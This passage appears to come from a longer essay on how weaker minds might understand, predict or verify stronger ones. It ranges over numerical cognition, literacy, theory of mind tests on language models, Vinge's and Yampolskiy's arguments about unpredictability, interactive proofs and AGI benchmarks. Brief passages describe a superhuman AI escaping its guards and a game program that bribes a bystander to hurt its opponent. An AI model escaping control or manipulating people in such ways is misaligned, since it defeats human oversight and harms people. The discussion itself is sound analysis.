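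The Pirahã therefore understood that one spool too many or too few would spoil the match, but they could not keep an exact number in mind once the spools were out of sight. A second study, *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008), found that English speakers match like the Pirahã when they are not allowed to count, so this limit has nothing to do with the Pirahã's brains.

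It is less clear whether number words only help people remember exact numbers or make it possible to think of them at all. Someone can match a visible row by putting one balloon next to each spool, without knowing how many there are. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested thirty adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who differ in how many number words they know. Participants matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. Pitt and colleagues concluded that counting makes it possible to think of large exact numbers.

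The symbols don't have to be words. They can be counters on an abacus, as Young points out in writing for the British Psychological Society. On some number tasks, children in northern Australia whose languages have no words for high exact numbers have also done as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, they used the positions of the objects instead of number words. Researchers can also underestimate how many number words a language has. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that Awetý has twenty, while earlier accounts had listed five or ten.

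### Do tools give us new capacities?

Wolpert doubts that our tools have given us any wholly new capacities. He suspects that they never could, because accidents in a species' evolutionary past limit what it can become.

Counting fits his view fairly well. People without number words can already match objects one to one and learn a series of words in order, and counting combines these two skills. A person who counts spools matches each spool to a word and then has to remember only the last word. With either skill alone, she couldn't tell a week later that a spool was missing, but we can see how combining them lets her do so.

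Reading is a harder case for Wolpert. In 1979, José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from made-up words, for instance to turn "purso" into "urso". Adults who had never learned to read succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for people from the same background who had learned to read as adults. Charles Read and colleagues reported in 1986 that Chinese adults who could read only characters did as badly on such tasks as the illiterate Portuguese adults, while those who had also learned an alphabetic spelling did well. So most people seem to need to learn an alphabet, not just learn to read, to hear speech as a string of separate sounds.

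The people who couldn't do this had talked all their lives and had no reason to think they were missing anything, much like people with aphantasia who take "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech. Wolpert could reply that the alphabet merely trained hearing and attention that people already had. Whoever devised the first alphabet must also have noticed some of the separate sounds without one. But if capacities are defined as broadly as hearing, hardly anything people learn could count as a new one. Under a narrower definition, the alphabet gave most of its users a new capacity.

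Literacy does not transform the whole mind, however. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it from friends and relatives instead of at school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they report that people who could read only this script did no better than their illiterate neighbours on most tests of memory and reasoning. They did better on tasks that resembled their everyday uses of the script. For example, Vai readers write many letters, and they were good at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it.

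### Extending a limit we can measure

A notation changes what people can do with the brains they have. To think about a better brain, we can take a limit that psychologists have measured and ask what a mind with a higher limit could do. This inference is relatively safe because a higher limit is more of something we know, and Mihailov and Dragomir argue that induction works when it goes from some cases of a kind to other cases of the same kind.

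Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, which Wolpert considers a striking sign of how limited we are. We can easily describe a mind that could repeat 700, enough for a page of telephone numbers. But even the figure of seven depends on technique. Around 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase had a student called Steve Faloon practise for more than 200 hours, and he went from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. When they gave him letters instead, he could still repeat only about six, so he had learned a technique for digits without increasing his short-term memory capacity.

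Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tried to measure a limit that people could not get round by grouping. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, fertiliser may help tomatoes only if the gardener waters them. In a three-way interaction, how much watering changes the fertiliser's effect depends on a third thing, such as the soil. Academics and graduate students who had experience with such interactions had to interpret them from graphs. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can relate about four variables at once.

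A mind with a limit of five or six variables would see at a glance what those academics could not. But a statistician can already calculate a five-way interaction. If each variable has two values, she only has to compare the averages of 32 combinations in the right order. She gets the correct number but may have no feel for what it means. Vlerick and Boudry describe the same condition in physicists who work with quantum mechanics.

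### Thinking about what others think

Theory of mind also has a limit of this kind. "Iago wants Othello to believe that Desdemona loves Cassio" contains three mental states, one inside another, so psychologists call it a third-order statement. Shakespeare intends the audience to realise this, which adds two more states and makes it fifth-order. Early studies suggested that most people lose track at around the fifth order, but in 2015 Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues found that people could follow the seventh, and that they did better when actors played out the scenes than when a narrator described them.

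Winnie Street and colleagues asked people and language models to judge whether statements about seven short stories, up to the sixth order, were true or false. The paper is dated 2026, but they first posted the results in 2024, and the models are older still. GPT-4 judged about 93% of the sixth-order statements correctly, and the adults about 82%. There were only fourteen such statements, of which GPT-4 got thirteen right. Its lead over the adults is real, but fourteen statements are a narrow basis for saying that it had a higher limit.

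Later tests showed that models' scores depend heavily on the stories used. In December 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues published a program designed to find stories that models get wrong. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o answered only 9% of the questions correctly, although the questions involved far fewer than six levels. Because the stories were chosen for their difficulty, 9% is not an estimate of GPT-4o's usual performance. But a being with a higher limit than ours should not lose track of who saw what in a simple story. Newer models would have to pass both kinds of test before we could credit them with a higher limit.

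A well-known puzzle shows what a mind with a higher limit could do. Several children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she is muddy. The children all answer truthfully and at the same time. They are all perfect reasoners and know this about each other.

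If only Ann is muddy, she sees no mud on anyone else and says yes to the first question. If Ann and Beth are both muddy, neither can tell at first. But Ann reasons that if she were clean, Beth would have seen no mud and said yes. Since Beth didn't, Ann must be muddy too. Beth reasons likewise, and both say yes to the second question. If a third child, Carla, is also muddy, Ann has to consider what Beth would think Carla would think if Ann and Beth were both clean, and it takes three questions. Each further muddy child adds another layer of reasoning about what the others think.

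Few people could think through twenty layers, but we can prove that twenty muddy children would all say yes to the twentieth question. Suppose we know that nineteen muddy children would all say yes to the nineteenth question. Each of the twenty children sees nineteen muddy faces. When those nineteen stay silent at the nineteenth question, the child knows that she must be muddy too. The same step takes us from one child to two, from two to three, and so on up to any number, so we can predict what the children would say without thinking through every layer ourselves.

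It also gives us a way to copy them. A child could count the muddy faces she sees, wait for that many questions, and say yes to the next one if nobody has spoken. She would get every answer right without considering what anyone thinks. So a perfect score wouldn't show whether a group of twenty children had twenty layers of theory of mind or a good rule. Psychologists have the same difficulty with the apes and with GPT-4.

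### Where extrapolation stops

We can use the puzzle to work out how such minds would behave in a case we made up to suit them. It is much less help in working out how twenty layers would affect their ordinary life, such as what they would find funny or how they would lie to each other.

There is a more serious limitation. We can extend the series upwards because we already have a theory of mind. The imaginary examiners, who have none, are at order zero. They could measure their own limits, extend each one, and predict a mind that remembers the positions of a thousand cats in a thousand boxes, but they would never arrive at the idea that somebody could be wrong about where a cat is.

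A new kind of capacity may appear, though, when an ordinary limit is raised. Halford and colleagues have argued that young children fail false-belief tasks because the tasks require them to relate three things at once, roughly where the object is, what the person has seen and where the person will look. Other psychologists give more weight to language or self-control. But if Halford is right, a mind that can relate only two things may need to relate just one more to understand that someone else is mistaken.

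Someone who extrapolated from a mind that relates two things would correctly predict one that relates three, but the prediction would include nothing about beliefs. In the same way, we can predict that a mind with a limit of six would relate six things, and we might be right that this would give it capacities with no human counterpart, without knowing what those capacities were.

### Talents that no human has

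In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times our speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

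The first two are extrapolations, since we know what it is to work faster or with more people. Only the third might involve capacities we lack. Bostrom supports it partly by comparing humans with other animals, and partly with an argument from specific human deficits. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but are able in most other ways. Others do well at most things but have great difficulty understanding social situations. Bostrom infers that these abilities depend on more than the brain's general processing power, because people can lack one of them and keep the rest.

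If so, there may be other talents that *everyone* lacks but that a brain with no more processing power than ours could have. He thinks that gaining one as useful to us as complex language would make us superintelligent.

The deficits support the first part of this argument. They show that a mind can have a specific gap and work well otherwise, and that the gap need not feel like one. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman with amusia to whom music sounded like pots and pans crashing on a kitchen floor. She had to learn from other people's behaviour that they were hearing something else.

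But we cannot learn from deficits whether further talents are possible, or what they would be like, because every capacity we know people can lack is one that other people have. We can say what a person with amusia is missing because most of us recognise tunes. If nobody did, doctors would have no reason to call the inability a deficit.

Biologists have given an animal a new capacity at least once. Male squirrel monkeys lack one of the pigments that most people have in their eyes, so they cannot tell red from green. In 2009, Katherine Mancuso and colleagues reported putting the gene for the missing pigment into the eyes of two adult males. About five months later, the monkeys began to pick out red and green patches that they had missed before. The experiment shows that an adult brain can use information it has never had before.

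Mancuso and colleagues knew what to expect because they could see red and green themselves, but they could have predicted the result without this experience. If someone added a pigment sensitive to ultraviolet light, which humans cannot see, we could use physics to predict which lights the monkey should learn to tell apart. We can anticipate an added capacity like this when we know what information it takes in. Bostrom's talents are harder to anticipate because they might be new ways of using information we already have.

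### Could an enhanced person explain it to us?

Unlike a monkey, a person who acquired a new capacity might be able to tell the rest of us what had changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives reasons to doubt that we would understand the report. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without having that kind of experience. Her simplest example is tasting a durian for the first time. She also imagines that all our friends have become vampires. They tell us that it is wonderful, and that we can't understand what it is like until we become vampires too.

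There may already be a witness of this kind. Most people have three types of colour receptor, but some women have a fourth. In 2010, Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 women who were likely to have four, and found one who could reliably tell apart mixtures of light that look identical to other people. She could say which mixtures differed, and the researchers could check her answers because they had made the mixtures. But she cannot tell the rest of us how the difference looks. Her position is the reverse of Dalton's when he asked his friends about the geranium.

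Paul's argument is about what experiences are like, but a person with a new cognitive capacity might be able to explain much else about it. A woman who has learned to read can tell an illiterate friend what reading is for and prove that it works by reading him a letter from his brother. She would find it harder to explain what it is like to hear a word as separate sounds. The best way to explain that would probably be to teach him, which would give him the capacity too. Teaching would not help if the capacity depended on a brain change he had not had.

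Perhaps the change could be gradual. Suppose a woman's mind improves in a hundred small steps, and some people stop at each step. She could explain each new idea to the people just behind her, they could explain it to those behind them, and so on down to us. But we still might not understand it, even if every step is small. Every generation of English speakers has understood its parents, yet hardly anyone today can read *Beowulf* without studying Old English. Unlike the poet, the woman remembers being like us and knows which explanations would have meant nothing to her then.

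She might also lose interest in explaining. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person cares about most. After a hundred such experiences, she might find our questions dull or think we had asked the wrong ones.

Finally, she might be wrong about what she had gained. Roberts and colleagues note that people who take smart drugs think the drugs work better than the evidence shows. In 1882, William James breathed nitrous oxide and felt that he was seeing the deepest truths of metaphysics. He wrote pages of notes, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?", but afterwards most of them seemed to him to be drivel. James could judge his notes once he was sober, but an enhanced person would not return to her earlier state to judge hers, and her friends could not tell just by reading them whether an idea was drivel or beyond their understanding. They would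 need her to predict something they could check, such as when a particular atom of radium will decay.

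## What can a weaker mind know about a stronger one?

In the 1960s the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published a story about a chimpanzee that a computer had made highly intelligent. He later tried to write about the first human to be enhanced, but his editor, John Campbell, turned the story down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of this. (Arbital was a reference website, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on advanced AI.)

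Campbell presumably meant that an author cannot give a character better thoughts than his own. Vinge came to believe that anyone who tries to foresee a greater intelligence has the same problem. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he expects such an intelligence by 2030 and describes science-fiction writers as feeling "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguishes weakly superhuman minds, which are only faster than ours, from *strongly* superhuman minds, which would also differ in ways he finds hard to describe. He doubts that running a dog's mind at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would produce a single human insight.

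But in the same essay, Vinge himself predicts that people could not keep even a weakly superhuman mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later it would find a way out. Vinge predicts this outcome without saying how the mind would escape.

### Predicting the result of a chess game

Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves without a machine's help. But they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty and presents it as a reply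 to the view that we can know nothing about minds superior to ours.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an imagined chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the move that looks best to him, whichever of them was playing. Yet he is confident that Kasparov will win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict the turns, but he can predict that the car will reach the airport, because he knows his friend wants to go there and trusts him to know the way.

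One reader replied that reaching a predictable result by unpredictable steps is unremarkable, since any thermostat does it. If we set one to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room for weeks ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people visit. The comparison is a good one. The result is predictable because the thermostat corrects for whatever happens, as a driver does when he finds a road closed. So this kind of predictability is not in itself a sign of great intelligence.

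Predicting that Deep Blue will win takes more than averaging over its possible moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that Deep Blue's opponent would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. If she has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of 20 moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to pick any of them. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, she has probably overlooked something.

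How sure can the weaker player be of the result? Chess players have ratings on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

When *D* is 400, the power of ten is 1/10, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + 1/10), which is 10/11 or about 91%. Over eleven games, the weaker player should expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve and gives 92%.

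The real figure is a little lower. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million games and found 836 with a rating difference of exactly 400 points, in which the stronger players scored 88.2%. He found that favourites generally did about as well as if their lead were five-sixths of the actual rating difference. A 400-point lead would then count as 333 points, for which the formula gives 87%. So the weaker player can forecast her score to within a few percentage points, although she can't name the moves that will beat her.

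Somebody who doesn't know how a knight moves could make the same forecast, because ratings depend only on who beat whom. But players have no rating until they have played, so we can't use ratings to predict that a new ability is coming. Deep Blue's programmers could predict something about its play before its first game, because they had built it to look for winning positions. Someone who knows neither a being's record nor its goal would have much less basis for a forecast.

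### Strategies that nobody has considered

A player who correctly expects to lose may still be surprised by how it happens. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. The agent need not be smarter than we are, since a program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching options they would never look at.

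Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the observer and the domain. The best chess programs are uncontainable for a novice within the game, but as Arbital points out, the novice can be quite sure that they won't reach out and knock the board over.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies that we could not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the tenth century who wants a cooler house. He might think of moving somewhere with better weather, or of running a stream through the living room. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it colder than the room. If we showed him an exact blueprint, he would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature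 or that electricity can drive a motor.

Once someone switched it on, he could easily tell whether it worked, because he can feel whether a room is cool. But he would have gone wrong if he had judged beforehand how cool a house could get from the methods he knew. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly concludes that we can't readily set a low upper limit on what strongly uncontainable agents might achieve.

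The man differs from us in knowledge, which some physics lessons would supply, so the example does not show that he lacks a cognitive capacity we have. A chimpanzee could not learn the physics from any lessons. Strong uncontainability covers both cases. It is a good reason to expect surprises from a stronger mind, but we can't infer from it whether we could understand those surprises once someone had explained them.

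Neither form of uncontainability arises in tic-tac-toe. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1), and people have worked out how never to lose. A superintelligence could at best draw against a person who knew how. She might not be able to predict its opening move, since all nine lead to a draw if both sides play well. But she would have considered every move it could make, and no fact unknown to her would make one of them better than she thinks.

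Arbital calls a problem rich if extra computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Chess is rich, and so are most practical problems. A problem can be very hard without being rich. If a safe has a random twenty-digit combination and gives no hint when a guess is close, a superintelligence limited to turning the dial has no better strategy than a child.

These limits hold only as long as the rules describe everything the agent can do. Arbital gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses some of its transistors as a radio, connects to the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The opponent's perfect knowledge of tic-tac-toe would not help her. The example is far-fetched, but its point is sound because every game takes place in a world much more complicated than the game.

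How often we should expect strategies of this kind depends on how well we know the domain. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments for and against expecting them. Chemists know enough about atoms to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. We know far less about human psychology, and people have often been surprised by what influences them. Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, and that we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

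Astronomy offers weak evidence the other way. We see no sign of other civilisations, and their absence would be harder to explain if some undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light, because they could have reached us from further away. We therefore have a little evidence about the limits of minds we have never met.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

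The argument works only if being able to predict a mind's decisions makes you as smart as that mind. In the muddy children puzzle, a child who follows the counting rule makes the same decisions as perfect reasoners without doing their reasoning. If being smart means making equally good decisions, she is as smart as they are, at least in this game. But if it means being able to think as they do, she isn't, and the argument fails.

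Yampolskiy's argument therefore works only with the meaning that concerns decisions. If a system decides better than any person could, no person can foresee all its decisions, because anyone who did could copy them and do just as well. However, this follows so directly from the definition that we learn little about the system from it. In particular, we don't learn whether the system has a capacity we lack or merely more of the capacities we have.

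The argument also has to specify that nobody can make the predictions unaided and in time to use them. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an informal version of the same claim, objects that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to get through one second of its search.

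Even then, Yampolskiy has shown only that she can't predict *all* the decisions, not how many she would miss. When a chess program has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it, however strong the program is. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and says only that their accuracy has a limit.

The proof relies on a step from predicting to copying, so it doesn't apply to predictions about results. Knowing that Deep Blue will win doesn't enable anyone to win as Deep Blue does. Yampolskiy acknowledges this and compares it to physics, where we can often predict how a process will turn out without following each atom.

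He also quotes two replies to Vinge that rely on predictions of this sort. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Bostrom goes much further and expects a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thinks its values will largely determine what the world looks like afterwards. He argues that because people will create it, they may be able to influence those values, and we could then predict the result by working out what its creators will want.

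Nielsen's method is safer, although it assumes that we have the relevant physics right. Bostrom's method resembles the prediction about the airport, but the passenger knows that his friend wants to get him there. If a superintelligence's creators failed to give it the values they intended, we could know exactly what they wanted and still be wrong about what it would try to achieve.

Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will never be possible because AI is unpredictable. His proof doesn't establish this, because we can sometimes rule out a whole class of actions without knowing which of the others a system will choose. For example, we may not know where a chess program will move its queen, but we can be sure that it won't move the queen like a knight. The transistor story is a reason to doubt that we could do this for everything that matters in the real world, but it is a separate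 argument.

### How to check an answer one could not have found

A weaker mind can sometimes test a stronger one on a problem that the weaker mind couldn't solve. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little that a claim is true. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so she tests it with questions. A prover can pass the test if the claim is true, but no prover, however clever, is likely to pass if it is false.

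One such proof concerns graphs, which here are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if we can turn one into the other by renaming the dots. For instance, a diagram of who is friends with whom keeps the same pattern if everybody changes their name. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover only has to say which dot in one corresponds to which dot in the other. The verifier can then check the lines one by one.

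It is much harder to prove that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. With 20 dots, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 possible renamings, or about 2.4 billion billion. A computer that tried a billion a second would need 77 years to rule them all out. Better methods exist and are usually quick, but none is known to be quick for every pair of graphs.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity*, give a proof that requires hardly any work from the verifier. Call the two graphs A and B. Each round goes like this:

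1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from A or B.
4. She checks the answer against her coin.

If A and B are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and a prover who can tell them apart will be right every time. If they are isomorphic, any scrambled graph is as likely to have come from A as from B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the coin toss. A bluffer has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a (1/2)²⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of passing twenty.

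After twenty correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the graphs differ and that the prover can tell them apart, even if she can't. She would learn less from a wrong answer, because the graphs might still differ and the prover might be bad at telling them apart.

The verifier has to keep her coin flips secret from the prover. Lecture notes on *zero-knowledge interactive proofs* explain that these proofs get their power from her random choices. If the prover could foresee her questions, he could write out all his answers in advance, and the conversation would be no better than an ordinary written proof. Yampolskiy is concerned that a stronger mind is unpredictable to a weaker one, whereas the weaker verifier succeeds here because the stronger prover can't predict her questions.

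Dalton could have tested his friends' colour vision in a similar way, with two ribbons that looked the same to him. He could have shown a friend one ribbon at a time, chosen by a coin toss, and asked which it was. But if one ribbon had a loose thread, a friend as colour-blind as Dalton could have used that to answer correctly. The graph test guards against such clues because the verifier gives the dots new random names each time, so the prover can use only the pattern of the lines.

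Computer scientists did not expect interactive proofs to be very powerful. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, records results from 1987 that seemed to suggest they might not be much more powerful than written proofs. Between 27 November and 26 December 1989, researchers announced three results that changed this view. The last was by Adi Shamir, whose *IP = PSPACE* (1992) gives the full proof.

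IP is the set of problems for which a verifier can check the answer in a reasonable time by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Shamir proved that the two sets are the same. For example, on a large board for the game Hex, a computer might take longer than the age of the universe to work out whether a player can force a win from some position. A powerful enough prover could still convince a verifier of the answer in a reasonable time.

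Roughly, the method turns the claim into a statement about the total of an enormous sum. The verifier can't add it up, so she asks the prover for a short formula that shows how part of the sum depends on one variable, *x*. If the prover has lied about the total, his formula must also be wrong. Two different formulas of this type agree at only a few values of *x*, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. So the verifier picks a value at random from a huge range and asks him to justify what his formula gives there. If he lied, he almost certainly has to defend another false claim, now with one variable fewer. When no variables are left, she can check his last claim with ordinary arithmetic.

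Shamir's theorem also limits what a verifier of this kind can check. A being with an oracle for the halting problem would know some answers that the verifier could not confirm. And because the theorem describes an ideal prover, it doesn't guarantee that an actual superior mind would be able or willing to answer the questions.

### When nobody can state the claim

These methods all require a definition of success. The rules of chess define a win, the man in the tenth century knows that he wants a cooler house, and the verifier knows what it means for two graphs to be different. But an observer can sometimes work out the goal without knowing it beforehand. If a room stays at 20°C through frosts and heatwaves, a visitor who has never heard of thermostats can work out that something is keeping it there.

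We might even recognise intelligence without working out its goal. In an example from Arbital, we find a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that somebody designed it and that it moves energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. This inference depends on knowing what pipes and cables are good for. Someone from the tenth century might recognise the pipes but would think the cables were very cold ropes.

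An adaptation of the graph test requires even less. Suppose a being shows us two pebbles that look identical to us and says that they differ in a way it can't explain. We could hide them, bring out one at random and ask which it was. After twenty correct answers, we would know that the pebbles differed and that the being could detect the difference, even though we couldn't say what it was.

We would not know whether it mattered. The being might have discovered a property of matter that no human has a concept of, or it might have noticed a scratch. We could rule out scratches by polishing the pebbles, and we could test every other ordinary explanation we thought of, but we could never be sure that we had thought of them all. The verifier doesn't have this problem with graphs, because it knows that only the pattern of lines can help the prover.

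The being also had to tell us which pebbles to use. People in the tenth century could not have asked a visitor from our time to find the bug in a computer program. They had no computers, so the skill would not have affected anything they saw her do. They might have lived with her for forty years and tested her on everything they could think of without discovering the skill, unless she mentioned it.

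## How could a capacity with no human counterpart be found in an AI system?

Researchers who study AI systems have some advantages over the visitor's tenth-century hosts. They can test the same system thousands of times, and they can read or change the numbers inside it while it runs. But they still have to decide what to look for, and most start from what people can do.

### Tests based on human abilities

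*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and vision, each worth up to 10% of a total score. Theory of mind comes under reasoning. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

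These areas are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. If people who remember word lists also tend to remember stories, for example, one ability may explain both results. This method can find an ability only if people differ in it, so it can't find a capacity that all humans lack. If people were tested on sensing electric fields, everyone would score zero and the analysis would find nothing.

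Hendrycks and colleagues use only part of the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory areas, explaining that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors. That is reasonable if the aim is to say when AI has reached human level. But the score stops at 100%, so a system with a dozen capacities unknown to us would get no extra points for them.

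Google DeepMind's list is also based on research on humans. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition, and propose comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, theirs explicitly allows for capacities it leaves out. They are certain that AI systems will develop some, and say that two already exist. One is perception by LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light, much as bats do with sound. The other is native image generation, in which a system produces a picture directly, whereas a person would have to draw it. Engineers built both on purpose, though, so nobody had to discover them.

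One ability on the list, which Burnell and colleagues call text perception, has no direct human equivalent. People take in text through their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives it already cut into numbered pieces. Burnell and colleagues still take their standard from humans, suggesting that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also judge only what a system can do, not how it does it, so they would not score a system differently for doing something familiar in an entirely new way.

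An earlier Google DeepMind paper, "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, goes further. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises its scale, which runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, superhuman AI that outperforms every human. Morris and colleagues suggest that a level 5 system might have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making excellent predictions from huge amounts of data, or communicating with animals.

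We would know how to test all of these skills. We could ask the person what she was thinking, wait to see whether the predictions came true, or watch what the animal did. Humans also already make predictions, so making much better ones would be a difference in degree. Morris and colleagues could name the skills in advance because people have wanted them for centuries. A skill whose results nobody has thought of wanting would be much harder to list.

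### Anthropocentric bias

Researchers can also misinterpret their test results. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) questions the assumption that benchmarks made for humans suit language models at all. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two such mistakes.

One error, called *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity being tested. For example, a researcher may ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question also requires judging grammar explicitly, which many fluent human speakers find hard too.

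A model may also need to write out intermediate steps before it can show a capacity. Asterisk compares the gibbons that could not pick tools up from the ground to GPT-3, which often failed mathematical word problems but did better when people added "Let's think step by step" to the question. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation before it answers.

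Comparisons with people can also be unfair. In one study of deeply nested sentences, humans outperformed language models, but only the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as the people or better.

Researchers can explain away any failure like this. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models were bad at. Kosinski made the same kind of excuse for the transparent bag. The excuse may be right, but it needs its own test. If a model still fails when it can use a program to count, then poor counting doesn't explain the failure.

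The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is assuming that a model has no real competence if it solves a problem differently from humans. Ornithologists were once surprised that birds could be clever without a neocortex, the part of the brain that mammals rely on for much of their thinking. Birds use other brain regions to do similar work.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, nine plus five is two. They found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the numbers by rotating around a circle, using trigonometry. Children don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers, so it seems reasonable to say that the network can add.

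In both mistakes, a researcher fails to credit a machine with something humans can do. She could avoid both and still overlook a capacity she has no test for. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that researchers start with human capacities but use them only to guide the search. As researchers learn how a model works, they can revise their list of capacities to fit it, and may end up with a quite different list. Biologists did something similar with bats, and Griffin eventually had to coin a new word, "echolocation".

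### Reading race from X-rays

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists do not think they can see race in an X-ray. But given one X-ray from a Black patient and another from a patient of a different race, a network could tell which was which between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the set of X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. The networks also identified race well from chest CT scans and, less reliably, from mammograms.

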